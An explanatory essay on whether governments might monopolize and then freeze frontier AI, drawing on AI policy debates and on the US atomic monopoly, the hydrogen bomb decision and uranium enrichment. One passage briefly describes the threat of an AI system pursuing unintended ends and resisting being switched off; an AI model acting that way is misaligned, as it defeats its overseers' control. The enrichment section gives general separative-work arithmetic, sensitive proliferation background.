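# Would governments monopolize frontier AI and then freeze it?

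## What it would mean to monopolize a technology and freeze it

To monopolize and freeze frontier AI, a government would first gain exclusive control of the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the work of building their successors. It would then deliberately stop frontier AI from becoming more capable. No government has announced such a policy, but officials, investors and researchers have discussed parts of it, usually with the atomic bomb in mind. States have also tried versions of each step on older technologies, including uranium enrichment, cryptography and satellite imagery.

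### Monopoly, denial, cap and freeze

A state has a monopoly when it, or a group it controls, is the only holder of a capability. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Denial means keeping a capability from others while continuing to develop it oneself. The US Department of Commerce pursued denial in 2023 with export controls on advanced AI chips. An export control is a law that requires a government licence before goods, software or knowledge go to foreigners. A cap is a fixed limit on how capable a technology may be. For example, the US government long limited the strength of the encryption products that American firms could sell abroad. A freeze is a decision by the holder of a capability to stop improving it. In the mid-1970s, molecular biologists halted certain experiments in splicing DNA until they understood the risks better.

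These are separate choices, and states have combined them in different ways. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the US research organization RAND, describes how the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred the exchange of information about industrial uses of atomic energy with other nations. The Act denied the technology to others without freezing it, since American laboratories went on building bombs. The encryption limits capped what foreign customers could get but left the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, free to use whatever it could devise. The DNA moratorium froze a technique that no country monopolized. Laboratories in many countries had the technique, and the pause held because all of them kept to it.

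A lead is the time a follower needs to match what the leader can do today. It can last indefinitely while both keep working. If the leader stops, an eighteen-month lead is gone in eighteen months, unless the follower is slowed because it is denied what it needs to catch up. A monopolist's freeze therefore lasts only if that denial continues or a cap binds the followers too.

### What building a frontier model takes

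A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from an enormous set of numbers, called model weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. During training, a computer feeds the network text, code and images, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this on a vast scale. Later rounds of training reward the network for completing tasks, such as fixing software.

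Developers count the effort as training compute, the number of calculations in floating-point operations (FLOP). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred million billion billion calculations. Compute budgets may grow a great deal further. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites forecasts that by 2030 developers could train models with 10,000 times the compute behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area.)

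Computation on this scale requires tens of thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centres to house, power and cool them. Many AI companies rent that capacity from cloud providers. Inputs with so few suppliers are chokepoints, because whoever controls one can cut others off. Skilled researchers are also scarce, and they take methods with them when they change employers. Their work produces algorithmic progress, which lowers the compute needed for a given capability, so capability can still rise gradually each year under a cap set in FLOP.

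Training a frontier model produces a file of weights, and whoever has the file can copy the model and run it on far less hardware than training took. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download. A would-be monopolist has to control chips and buildings, which inspectors can count and police can lock, but also weights and methods, which nobody can take back once they have leaked. Vermeer found the same difference in older technologies and concluded that effective control has rested mainly on physical assets. An earlier RAND study, which Hastings-Woodhouse cites, found that stopping well-resourced states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. This finding supports state custody but doesn't establish whether it would be enough.

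### Why a government might want either step

Military advantage is the clearest motive for a monopoly. In 2026 the US company Anthropic released a model called Mythos only to selected organizations because it was good at finding software vulnerabilities. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, by June the NSA was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

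The same model shows why governments fear misuse, since a tool that helps the NSA would also help a criminal gang. This fear supports a monopoly, because fewer holders means fewer places to steal the model from. It also supports a freeze, though less directly, because a model that is never built can't be stolen. But a freeze would not prevent misuse of models that already exist.

Fear of losing control of AI is a more direct reason for a freeze. The worry is that a system more capable than its makers will pursue ends they did not intend, and that they will be unable to switch it off. Hastings-Woodhouse treats losing control as irreversible, and as dangerous whichever country built the system. If she is right, keeping the technology from other countries gives little protection by itself. A monopoly helps mainly by removing rivals who could pull ahead of a government that stopped.

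A monopoly would also give a government more power at home. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded on 27 February 2026 by directing every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, in a post quoted in MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026). A government that owned the model would face no such veto from a supplier. Its citizens might be worse off without that veto, and Hastings-Woodhouse lists internal power grabs among the emergencies for which a state project should have a plan ready. A government could also want a freeze for domestic reasons, such as protecting jobs or keeping a company from becoming more powerful than the state.

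These motives conflict. A state wants a monopoly largely because it fears a rival, and the same fear makes it reluctant to stop, since its lead would shrink with every month it stood still. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the administration's approach to China was to "compete like hell" while keeping the competition from turning into conflict. Denying a rival the technology can also intensify the rivalry. The Cairo Review argues that the more catastrophic frontier AI looks, the stronger the American case for controls on China becomes, and the more reason Beijing has to see American AI companies as part of a national-security project and hedge against them.

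The tension eases if the lead is long. A government years ahead of its rivals could pause for some of that time and still be ahead, and one that believed nobody would ever catch up would have no competitive reason to continue. The choice to freeze therefore depends heavily on how long leaders think their lead is. They have misjudged this before, as when some American policymakers expected the nuclear monopoly to last indefinitely.

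### Who has raised the prospect

The best-known claim that a government planned something like this comes from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups. He made it to the journalist Bari Weiss in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* (December 2024). MRC Free Speech America, a conservative advocacy group, quotes him as saying that Biden officials foresaw "two or three big companies working closely with the government" and would "wrap them in a government cocoon", protect them from competition and dictate what they did. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) adds his recollection that officials told him outright not to fund AI start-ups.

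A month later, Andreessen gave the *New York Times* more detail in an interview excerpted in Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*. He said that he and his partner Ben Horowitz met senior White House staff in May 2024 and objected that no one could ban open-source AI, because it was only mathematics and code on the internet. According to Andreessen, the staff answered, "We classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War", and said the government would do the same for mathematics or AI if it had to. In AWG's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), Horowitz says he told an official that restricting models meant outlawing mathematics, and that the official replied "Yes, we can do that" and pointed to nuclear physics in the 1940s.

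The other side has offered little in reply. Sullivan said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that a conversation he had with Andreessen had a very different tone, though it is unclear whether he meant the same meeting. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Weiss "I don't think it's true" and said of the administration's meetings with AI companies, "Never anything like that". But Altman could speak only for meetings he attended, and he runs one of the companies that such a plan might have protected.

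Public policy at the time favored competition. The White House's *Readout of White House Meeting on Competition Policy and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) promised to promote it and to pilot a program giving smaller companies access to computing power. In *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming* (2025), the journalist Ezra Klein put Andreessen's criticism to Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser. Buchanan defended the chip controls and said it was reasonable to have no detailed plan for 2027 or 2028.

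The investors' earlier version was milder too. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes their July 2024 podcast, in which they complained that the White House thought it knew "only a few companies will be able to field big models". The later accounts describe an intention rather than a forecast about the market. Since both partners recall the remark about classified physics, an official may well have made it, but a remark in a meeting doesn't show that the government adopted a plan. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, endorsed Andreessen's account with the word "True" in March 2026, adding only that some of Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic.

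Even if Andreessen's account is accurate, it doesn't describe a freeze. The officials in it wanted a domestic monopoly of a few closely controlled companies, with secrecy if necessary, and wanted to keep the technology from other countries. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further in public. Its 2024 report, as quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to racing to AGI and acquiring it. The Commission wanted a lead and didn't propose a point at which to stop.

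Hastings-Woodhouse comes closest to combining a monopoly with a freeze. She takes no position on whether Washington should centralize AGI development, but asks how it could do so with less risk. In the project she describes, work would have to stop beyond set thresholds of danger. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and a board of technical experts, with binding authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model. She also suggests that the government could use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and direct the distribution of scarce materials. By claiming the necessary computing resources for its own project, the government could in effect ban frontier training elsewhere without nationalizing any company. She concedes that this reading of the Act is open to dispute, especially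 without approval from Congress or the courts.

A government could also monopolize frontier AI gradually. The Cairo Review expects Washington to start with reporting and testing, then set conditions on training runs and releases, and then bring the companies into classified development, with nationalization a last resort after a crisis. Four developments could speed this up: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, a big training run that regulators learn of too late, military dependence on frontier models, or a Chinese breakthrough. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligent AI, and with the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, the government intervened directly in a release. The Chinese state has less need to seize companies because it has so many other ways to steer them, and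 a takeover might drive away the engineers it depends on. None of the stages in the Cairo Review's forecast includes a freeze, and calls for a slowdown are a separate part of the debate.

### How historical comparisons mislead

Vermeer examined four technologies whose governance influential people had proposed copying for AI: nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. None matched AI closely. Nuclear weapons depend on materials that inspectors can track, while the end product of AI development is digital files. He warned that pursuing a monopoly over frontier AI might prove "similarly unrealistic" to the American hope of remaining the only country with the bomb. Frontier AI looks like a hybrid of his cases. Training a new model takes resources on an industrial scale, as enriching uranium does, whereas copying a finished one is about as easy as copying encryption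 software. Comparing AI with only one of these makes a monopoly look either too easy or hopeless. Vermeer also wrote in 2024 that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail of nuclear ones, but Mythos has since given governments a concrete case to plan around, at least for cyberattacks.

Famous cases are also a poor sample, because people remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, and mostly forget the technologies that were proposed but never built. States abandoned most of the thirty-odd nuclear weapons programmes that they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, even after an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Nobody built the ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, which would have been some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Contemporaries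 can also badly overestimate how widely a weapon will spread. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them.

Secrecy makes it hard to count how often states give up a technology. A state that drops a project in secret goes uncounted, and one that secretly continues after promising to stop is counted as a success until somebody exposes it. Motives are also hard to establish. When a government abandons a weapon, later observers tend to decide that it would never have worked, and they stop counting the case as restraint. Sometimes they are right, since cost or redundancy explains many cancellations. The technologies that states gave up on their own also tended to have traits that frontier AI lacks or has only weakly, such as a long development period without a profitable product, control by a single institution, or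 public dislike. States stop more often than most people suppose, but few of the precedents involve a technology that already earned as much money as frontier AI does.

Asking three questions about a historical case helps avoid reading too much into it. Could the leader hold its lead, and for how long? Did the leader itself stop, or did it only try to stop others? How did safety compare with what would probably have happened otherwise? The last question is the hardest to answer because nobody can observe what would have happened if the leader had chosen differently.

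The DNA moratorium shows that the leading laboratories can stop research even when no country has a lead to protect. Research resumed under agreed safety rules after a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975. Scientists later called for similar restraint in editing the genes of human embryos, but in 2018 a researcher in China announced the birth of the first edited babies. Vermeer attributes the difference largely to consensus. The biologists of the 1970s were a small community debating a narrow question of laboratory safety, and they agreed that the risk was real.

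## The American atomic monopoly and the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, 1945 to 1950

Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, the United States in 1945 had a monopoly on its new technology, the atomic bomb. The monopoly lasted four years, and the government tried to prolong it by controlling uranium and information. After the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, a committee of scientists who had led the wartime work proposed not building the next weapon, the hydrogen bomb. President Truman overruled them three months later.

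### Buying up the ore

An atomic bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which reactors make from uranium, so both routes to the bomb start with uranium ore. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, set out to buy as much ore as he could. According to the Nuclear Museum, he compiled information on more than fifty countries, and the project hid the cost from Congress by moving tens of millions of dollars into his personal bank account. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy the ore. Its main source was the Belgian Congo, which had the richest ore then known. The agreement with Belgium, printed in the State Department's *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs*, provided for ore containing about 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide.

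According to minutes of the Combined Policy Committee, through which the United States, Britain and Canada managed their atomic work, Groves explained in December 1945 that the Trust sought exclusive control of all deposits, wherever they were. The committee approved. The Trust wanted all of Portugal's uranium, although a country that obtained it could have done little more than extensive experiments. In Travancore, in southern India, British negotiators had gained control of exports of monazite, a sand containing thorium, which can also serve as a raw material for nuclear fuel. Groves hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years.

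That same month Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, reported that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97% of the uranium output of the countries then producing it, but he conceded that controlling all the world's uranium was impossible. The group held only 35% of the big low-grade deposits that a country might develop over ten years or more if it ignored the expense, and the Soviet Union and Argentina held the rest. Groves doubted that the Soviet Union could use its ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

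The Trust had made uranium very expensive for the Soviet Union. This would have stopped a buyer with a limited budget, but Stalin's government disregarded the cost. It mined low-grade ore in Central Asia, took over mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and used forced labour.

### Secrecy by law

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before any government asked them to. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts how Leo Szilard led an effort to withhold results that might help Nazi Germany. One unpublished paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but could never get enough of it. Most of the underlying physics was already in print, and the secret was valuable because it was a single fact that the Germans had missed.

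The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most useful fact, that an atomic bomb could work. Days later the US government published an official history by the physicist Henry Smyth, which outlined the methods that had succeeded. An order of 15 August 1945, preserved in State Department records, forbade any further release of information on the bomb's design or production without the president's approval.

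The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government an atomic monopoly within the United States too. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave it ownership of all fissionable material in the country and of nearly all the plants that could make it. The Act also defined a category of "restricted data", covering the manufacture of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use for power. Under ordinary classification, an official has to decide that a document is secret. Restricted data is what lawyers call "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen with no access to government files, and stays secret until the government releases it.

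The best-known test of this rule came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced it together from unclassified documents and interviews. The government argued that the article still contained restricted data, and a federal judge barred publication. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The article appeared that November. No higher court ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional, so its legal strength is still uncertain. Mark and Scher, who consider the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, expect courts to allow such a ban only where publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

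The Act also cut Britain off from American help, although British scientists had helped build the bomb. The State Department's *1952 FRUS Staff Study* (1952) describes the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which neither country was to use the bomb against third parties without the other's consent. State Department files record that Britain had let wartime ore go to American weapons production even though this left it without any reserve. In December 1945 the American, British and Canadian governments were still drafting an agreement to replace the wartime one. Congress, which knew little about these promises, passed the Act the next summer. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. Losing American help slowed the British programme but strengthened the argument in London for pursuing it.

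### The Baruch Plan

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly under certain conditions, even as it tightened its control. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who later became the AEC's first chairman, proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run every dangerous stage of nuclear work. The group didn't think inspection alone would be enough, because much of the same equipment is used for both power stations and bombs. If the authority alone could lawfully run such plants, any plant run by a country would be a clear warning.

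The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishments for violators, and no country could veto them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. A treaty would first ban the bomb, its owners would destroy their stocks within three months, and controls would come later. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto or to accept foreign managers and inspectors on its territory. It abstained in December when the UN's atomic commission approved the American version, and the Security Council never adopted the plan.

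*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews several explanations for the Baruch Plan's failure. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe add the growing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. The plan's terms gave Moscow some reason for suspicion. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines to inspection and stop its bomb work while the United States still had bombs, and even after the last bomb was gone, American physicists would have known how to build another. Gromyko's counterproposal asked the United States to disarm first and trust that controls would follow. But better terms might not have helped, since Stalin had already ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945.

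### The end of the monopoly

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that at the end of the war most American scientists expected a Soviet bomb in four or five years. He adds that most officials had forgotten this estimate or never heard it, and thought of the Soviet Union as technologically backward. Groves had spoken of as long as twenty years, and in the summer of 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date. Forecasts based mainly on physics and engineering were more accurate than those based on the Soviet Union's limited ore and industry.

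By common estimates, espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building its first atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium weapon in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Espionage can't have saved much more time than that, because a design is useless without plutonium, and the first Soviet production reactor started only in June 1948. Time's *A Matter of Energy* noted that the first Soviet test showed the Russians must already have built a large atomic plant. Soviet engineers had to build that plant themselves, and in 1951 they tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design.

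A shortage of uranium ore probably delayed the Soviet project more than any missing idea. In 1945 Soviet teams in Germany found roughly 100 tons of uranium oxide, about the quantity that Groves's letter had treated as the minimum working stock for an atomic project. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, estimated that this find alone saved a year. The time saved on material and the time saved on design can't be added together, because whichever was ready first would have had to wait for the other. On this evidence, American control of ore may have delayed the Soviet bomb somewhat, while secrecy about the design delayed it very little. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz discusses, draws the lesson that even with security like that at Los Alamos, rival AI teams would get the key ideas and stay close behind.

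### The proposal to leave the hydrogen bomb unbuilt

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen or thermonuclear bomb, which officials in 1949 called the "Super", gets much of its energy by fusing light ones, mainly deuterium, a cheap and plentiful form of hydrogen. The designers hoped to use an atomic bomb to ignite the fusion. Theoretical work had gone on for seven years at low priority, with no practical result. The United States had not frozen its weapons work during its monopoly, and its stock of atomic bombs grew from a handful to well over a hundred. But it had been in no hurry to develop the hydrogen bomb while it had no rival.

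That changed within weeks of the Soviet test. On 5 October 1949 Lewis Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners, urged his colleagues to make an intensive effort on the Super, and the commission asked its scientific advisers for an opinion. The General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October under Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. None of the eight members present supported a high-priority programme, even though they thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

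They also wanted to go faster on almost everything else. They recommended more atomic bombs, smaller ones for the battlefield, and "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion fuel makes fission more efficient. They were effectively proposing to cap explosive power while working vigorously on weapons below the cap.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment and wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced". They argued that the weapon's only distinctive use was to destroy a vast area and the people in it, because it would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs and a builder could always make it bigger by adding deuterium. They also thought that holding such a weapon would turn world opinion against the United States.

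They argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from trying to build a hydrogen bomb, and that if the Soviet Union used one, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with its stock of atomic bombs. On this reasoning, the United States could forgo the weapon even if the Soviet Union did not. They hoped that American restraint would set an example and help limit "the totality of war", though they did not explain in their report why Stalin would follow the example.

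The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi condemned the hydrogen bomb even more strongly, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they linked American restraint to a pledge by other nations not to develop it either. They argued that the pledge would not need inspectors, because a country developing the bomb would have to test it and others would probably detect the test. They also thought the existing American atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation if a country cheated.

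At the 1954 hearing that ended his security clearance, Oppenheimer agreed that the majority's statement had opposed the whole hydrogen bomb programme, not only a crash effort (quoted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*). He added that the members had told the AEC at the time that their opposition could not be unqualified and permanent.

### The replies and Truman's decision

The AEC split three to two over the hydrogen bomb. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum that Chairman Lilienthal sent to Truman on 9 November, he, Smyth and Sumner Pike recommended against building it for the time being. Lilienthal thought it would add nothing to American strength and would deepen the public's belief that atomic weapons were a cheap answer to every military problem. Smyth pointed out that a decision not to build was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean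 and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control and to build the bomb if that failed. Dean objected that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly".

All five accepted that the Russians knew the basic ideas behind the Super and could probably develop it about as fast as the Americans. They also agreed that, compared with building more atomic bombs, the Super might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy by 1956. Their disagreement was therefore about how much it would matter if only the Soviet Union had one.

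In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) argued that the United States had to be as completely armed as any possible enemy. He thought a Soviet project might already be well along, and he didn't expect "a government of atheists" to give up a weapon on moral grounds. He also argued that the Kremlin would not believe an American promise to abstain, and that if Washington changed its mind during a crisis, the reversal might look hostile. This directly answered Smyth's view that a decision to stop would be easy to reverse. Strauss also corrected the AEC's warning that perhaps ten hydrogen bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, noting that later studies had raised the estimate to many hundreds.

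The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called sole Soviet possession of the hydrogen bomb "intolerable" and wrote that American restraint would not stop others from building it. They thought the bomb might deter war and make better use of scarce ore, and that these military reasons decisively outweighed the moral objections.

Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, had championed the Super since the early 1940s. According to York, Teller and his allies argued that the Soviets would eventually build a hydrogen bomb, so giving up the Super would make the United States a second-class power at best and amount to surrender at worst. They also saw no moral difference between the Super and any other weapon, York writes. In a March 1950 article, Teller added that the public and its representatives, not scientists, should decide whether to build it.

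McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, reconstructed the decision in a 1982 article for The New York Review of Books. The public had hardly heard of the debate over the hydrogen bomb. Even George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, did not know how many atomic bombs his country had, so it was hard for him to judge whether it needed a bigger one. Acheson, by then secretary of state, talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why Stalin would follow an American example of restraint. Truman already found the Joint Chiefs persuasive, and newspaper stories in January made him want to act before he was forced to.

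On 31 January 1950 Acheson, Lilienthal and the defense secretary, Louis Johnson, recommended to Truman that he go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. The meeting lasted seven minutes. According to Acheson's assistant, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" When they said yes, he replied that there was no choice. Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, told the public that he had directed the AEC to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until the world had a satisfactory plan for international control. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

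Formally, the January decision was only to find out whether the weapon was possible. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* quotes the recommendation, which raised the question of whether a feasibility programme would prejudge the larger choices. The advisory committee had given reason to think it would. Only a real test could settle whether a design worked, so establishing feasibility would mean building and exploding a hydrogen bomb.

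### What stopping would have cost

The American lead over the following years can be read from the dates of the tests.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| First test with a substantial fusion reaction | May 1951 | August 1953 | 2 years 3 months |
| First large hydrogen explosion | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
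| First large hydrogen explosion suited to delivery by aircraft | March 1954 | November 1955 | 1 year 9 months |

The American test of 1 November 1952, called Mike, yielded about ten megatons, or ten million tons of TNT. It used a method that Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had found in early 1951 for making a small atomic explosion ignite a fusion explosion of almost any size. The Soviet bomb of 12 August 1953 worked differently and yielded a few hundred kilotons, less than a purely atomic bomb that the Americans had tested the previous November. The Soviet Union tested its first true equivalent of Mike on 22 November 1955.

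York used this record to estimate what might have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and that the United States would have started a crash programme only after the Soviet test of August 1953. He estimated that, with better computers and the results of the booster work, the United States would have had its own large hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. In the worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would have had one in November 1955, as it actually did. A lead of a few months for either side would have mattered little, because each would have needed years to build up a stockpile, and the United States had far more atomic bombs in the meantime.

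York thought it more likely that the Soviet bomb would have come years later, since Mike had shown Soviet scientists that a much better design existed. He suggested that they might have learned about the design from Mike's fallout, but their equipment was probably not good enough, so that part of his reasoning is now weaker. The worst case, which is the one that matters for judging the risk, doesn't depend on that point. York knew the dates of the Soviet program, while Truman had to allow for Strauss's fear that the Soviets were already ahead.

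Bundy found York's argument convincing technically but not politically. He wrote in The New York Review of Books that a president who renounced the weapon could not have escaped severe damage if the Soviet Union had then appeared to break through. The hydrogen bomb decision therefore supports the view that a leader facing a capable rival will not stop, but mainly as a claim about politics. The United States could probably have held off developing the weapon for three years without losing its overall military advantage. Its most senior scientific advisers and most of the AEC were willing to try this, but the people accountable for the outcome were not. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, not how much harm a delay would do.

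Truman also had fewer options before him than he could have had. Bundy argued that the United States could have proposed a ban on thermonuclear tests, building on what Fermi and Rabi had written. Neither country could rely on a hydrogen bomb it had never tested, and each could detect a large test from outside the other's borders, as the Americans had just done. Both could have continued theoretical work as insurance. The Baruch Plan had failed partly over inspection, but a test ban would not have needed inspectors, and in 1963 the two countries agreed to an uninspected ban on tests in the atmosphere. Nobody proposed the idea to Truman. Oppenheimer told Kennan that autumn that any plan looser than the existing American proposal would cause too much dissent inside the government to be ready in time.

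It is much less clear that Stalin would have accepted. Bundy found no sign of Soviet hesitation about building the weapon. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness and pressed on either way. His judgment is strong evidence against the majority's hope that the Soviets would follow an American example of restraint, but weaker evidence against a mutual ban, since a Soviet test would have released the Americans from it.

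The idea did reach the government in 1952, before Mike. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) show Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American wartime science, suggesting that each country promise not to test a hydrogen bomb. This would be an easy way to learn whether the Soviet Union kept its word. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of planning, had said earlier in the meeting that "freezing" armaments was useful only as a step towards a wider agreement. He later opposed Bush's proposal, arguing that the Soviet Union would use a ban to catch up and then break it with a test of its own. By then the Americans had scheduled a test of a design they expected to work, so a pause meant giving up a success that seemed close. Acheson and the new defense secretary, Robert Lovett, dismissed the proposal in October. Truman never saw it, and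 Mike went off on schedule three weeks later.

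## Uranium enrichment: limiting who may enrich, and how far

Buying up uranium ore had not kept the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Enrichment, which turns natural uranium into bomb material, looked easier to control because for about twenty years it required a factory that few states could afford. The United States tried to remain the main supplier of enriched uranium and to keep the enrichment methods secret. Later, governments also tried to limit how far a country could enrich uranium, most ambitiously in the 2015 agreement with Iran.

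### Separative work

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Most power reactors need 3 to 5% uranium-235, and bomb designers want about 90%. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically, so a plant has to turn the uranium into a gas and separate them by weight. A gaseous-diffusion plant pumps the gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. A gas centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall. Each pass enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers link many machines in a cascade, with each stage feeding richer gas to the next.

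They measure the effort in separative work units. Each kilogram of uranium has a value that depends on x, its fraction of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The value is zero for an even mixture and rises towards either pure isotope. The work a plant must do is the total value of the uranium that leaves it minus the total value of the uranium that went in. To make 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium, leaving 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste (tails), a plant needs 218.2 kg of feed and discards 217.2 kg of tails. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. The total value is about 1,255.6 for the product and tails and 1,062.6 for the feed, so the plant must do 193 units of work.

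Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 3.67% uranium-235, the limit in the Iran agreement, only 26 are left, and the plant has far less material to process from then on.

| Starting material | Amount needed for 1 kg at 90% | Share of the work already done | Units still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 218 kg | 0% | 193 |
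| 3.67% | 27 kg | 64% | 69 |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 90% | 18 |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 98% | 5 |

A state in a hurry can cut the remaining work further by using more feed and leaving more uranium-235 in the tails. In *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, Krass (1983) considered a country that diverts 3% enriched reactor fuel to a secret plant. Making 20 kg of 90% enriched uranium, which Krass took as enough for one weapon, would require 890 kg of fuel and 1,044 separative work units, and would leave tails of about 1%. A plant with 4,000 fairly modest centrifuges could do this in about six days, in a building 63 metres square.

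Capping only the level of enrichment leaves a short path to a bomb. A country could stay at 3.67% for years while it stockpiled uranium and installed centrifuges, then enrich the stockpile to weapons grade in days or weeks. Lengthening that time requires limits on the stockpile and the number of centrifuges as well.

### The American supply monopoly

The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered 44 acres under one roof and employed some 12,000 people at its peak. By 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes these figures from R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser. Few governments could build such a plant, and after the war the United States had far more capacity than its weapons needed.

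The United States used this surplus as leverage. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had barred nearly all nuclear cooperation, but a new Act in 1954 let the government supply reactors and fuel to countries that accepted inspection and promised peaceful use. The government kept enrichment technology secret, partly so that customers would keep needing American fuel. When France asked Britain for help with a diffusion plant, the United States objected, citing the wartime Quebec Agreement, and the talks ended in early 1955. The United States then offered western Europe cheap enriched uranium, which removed much of the reason to build a joint European plant.

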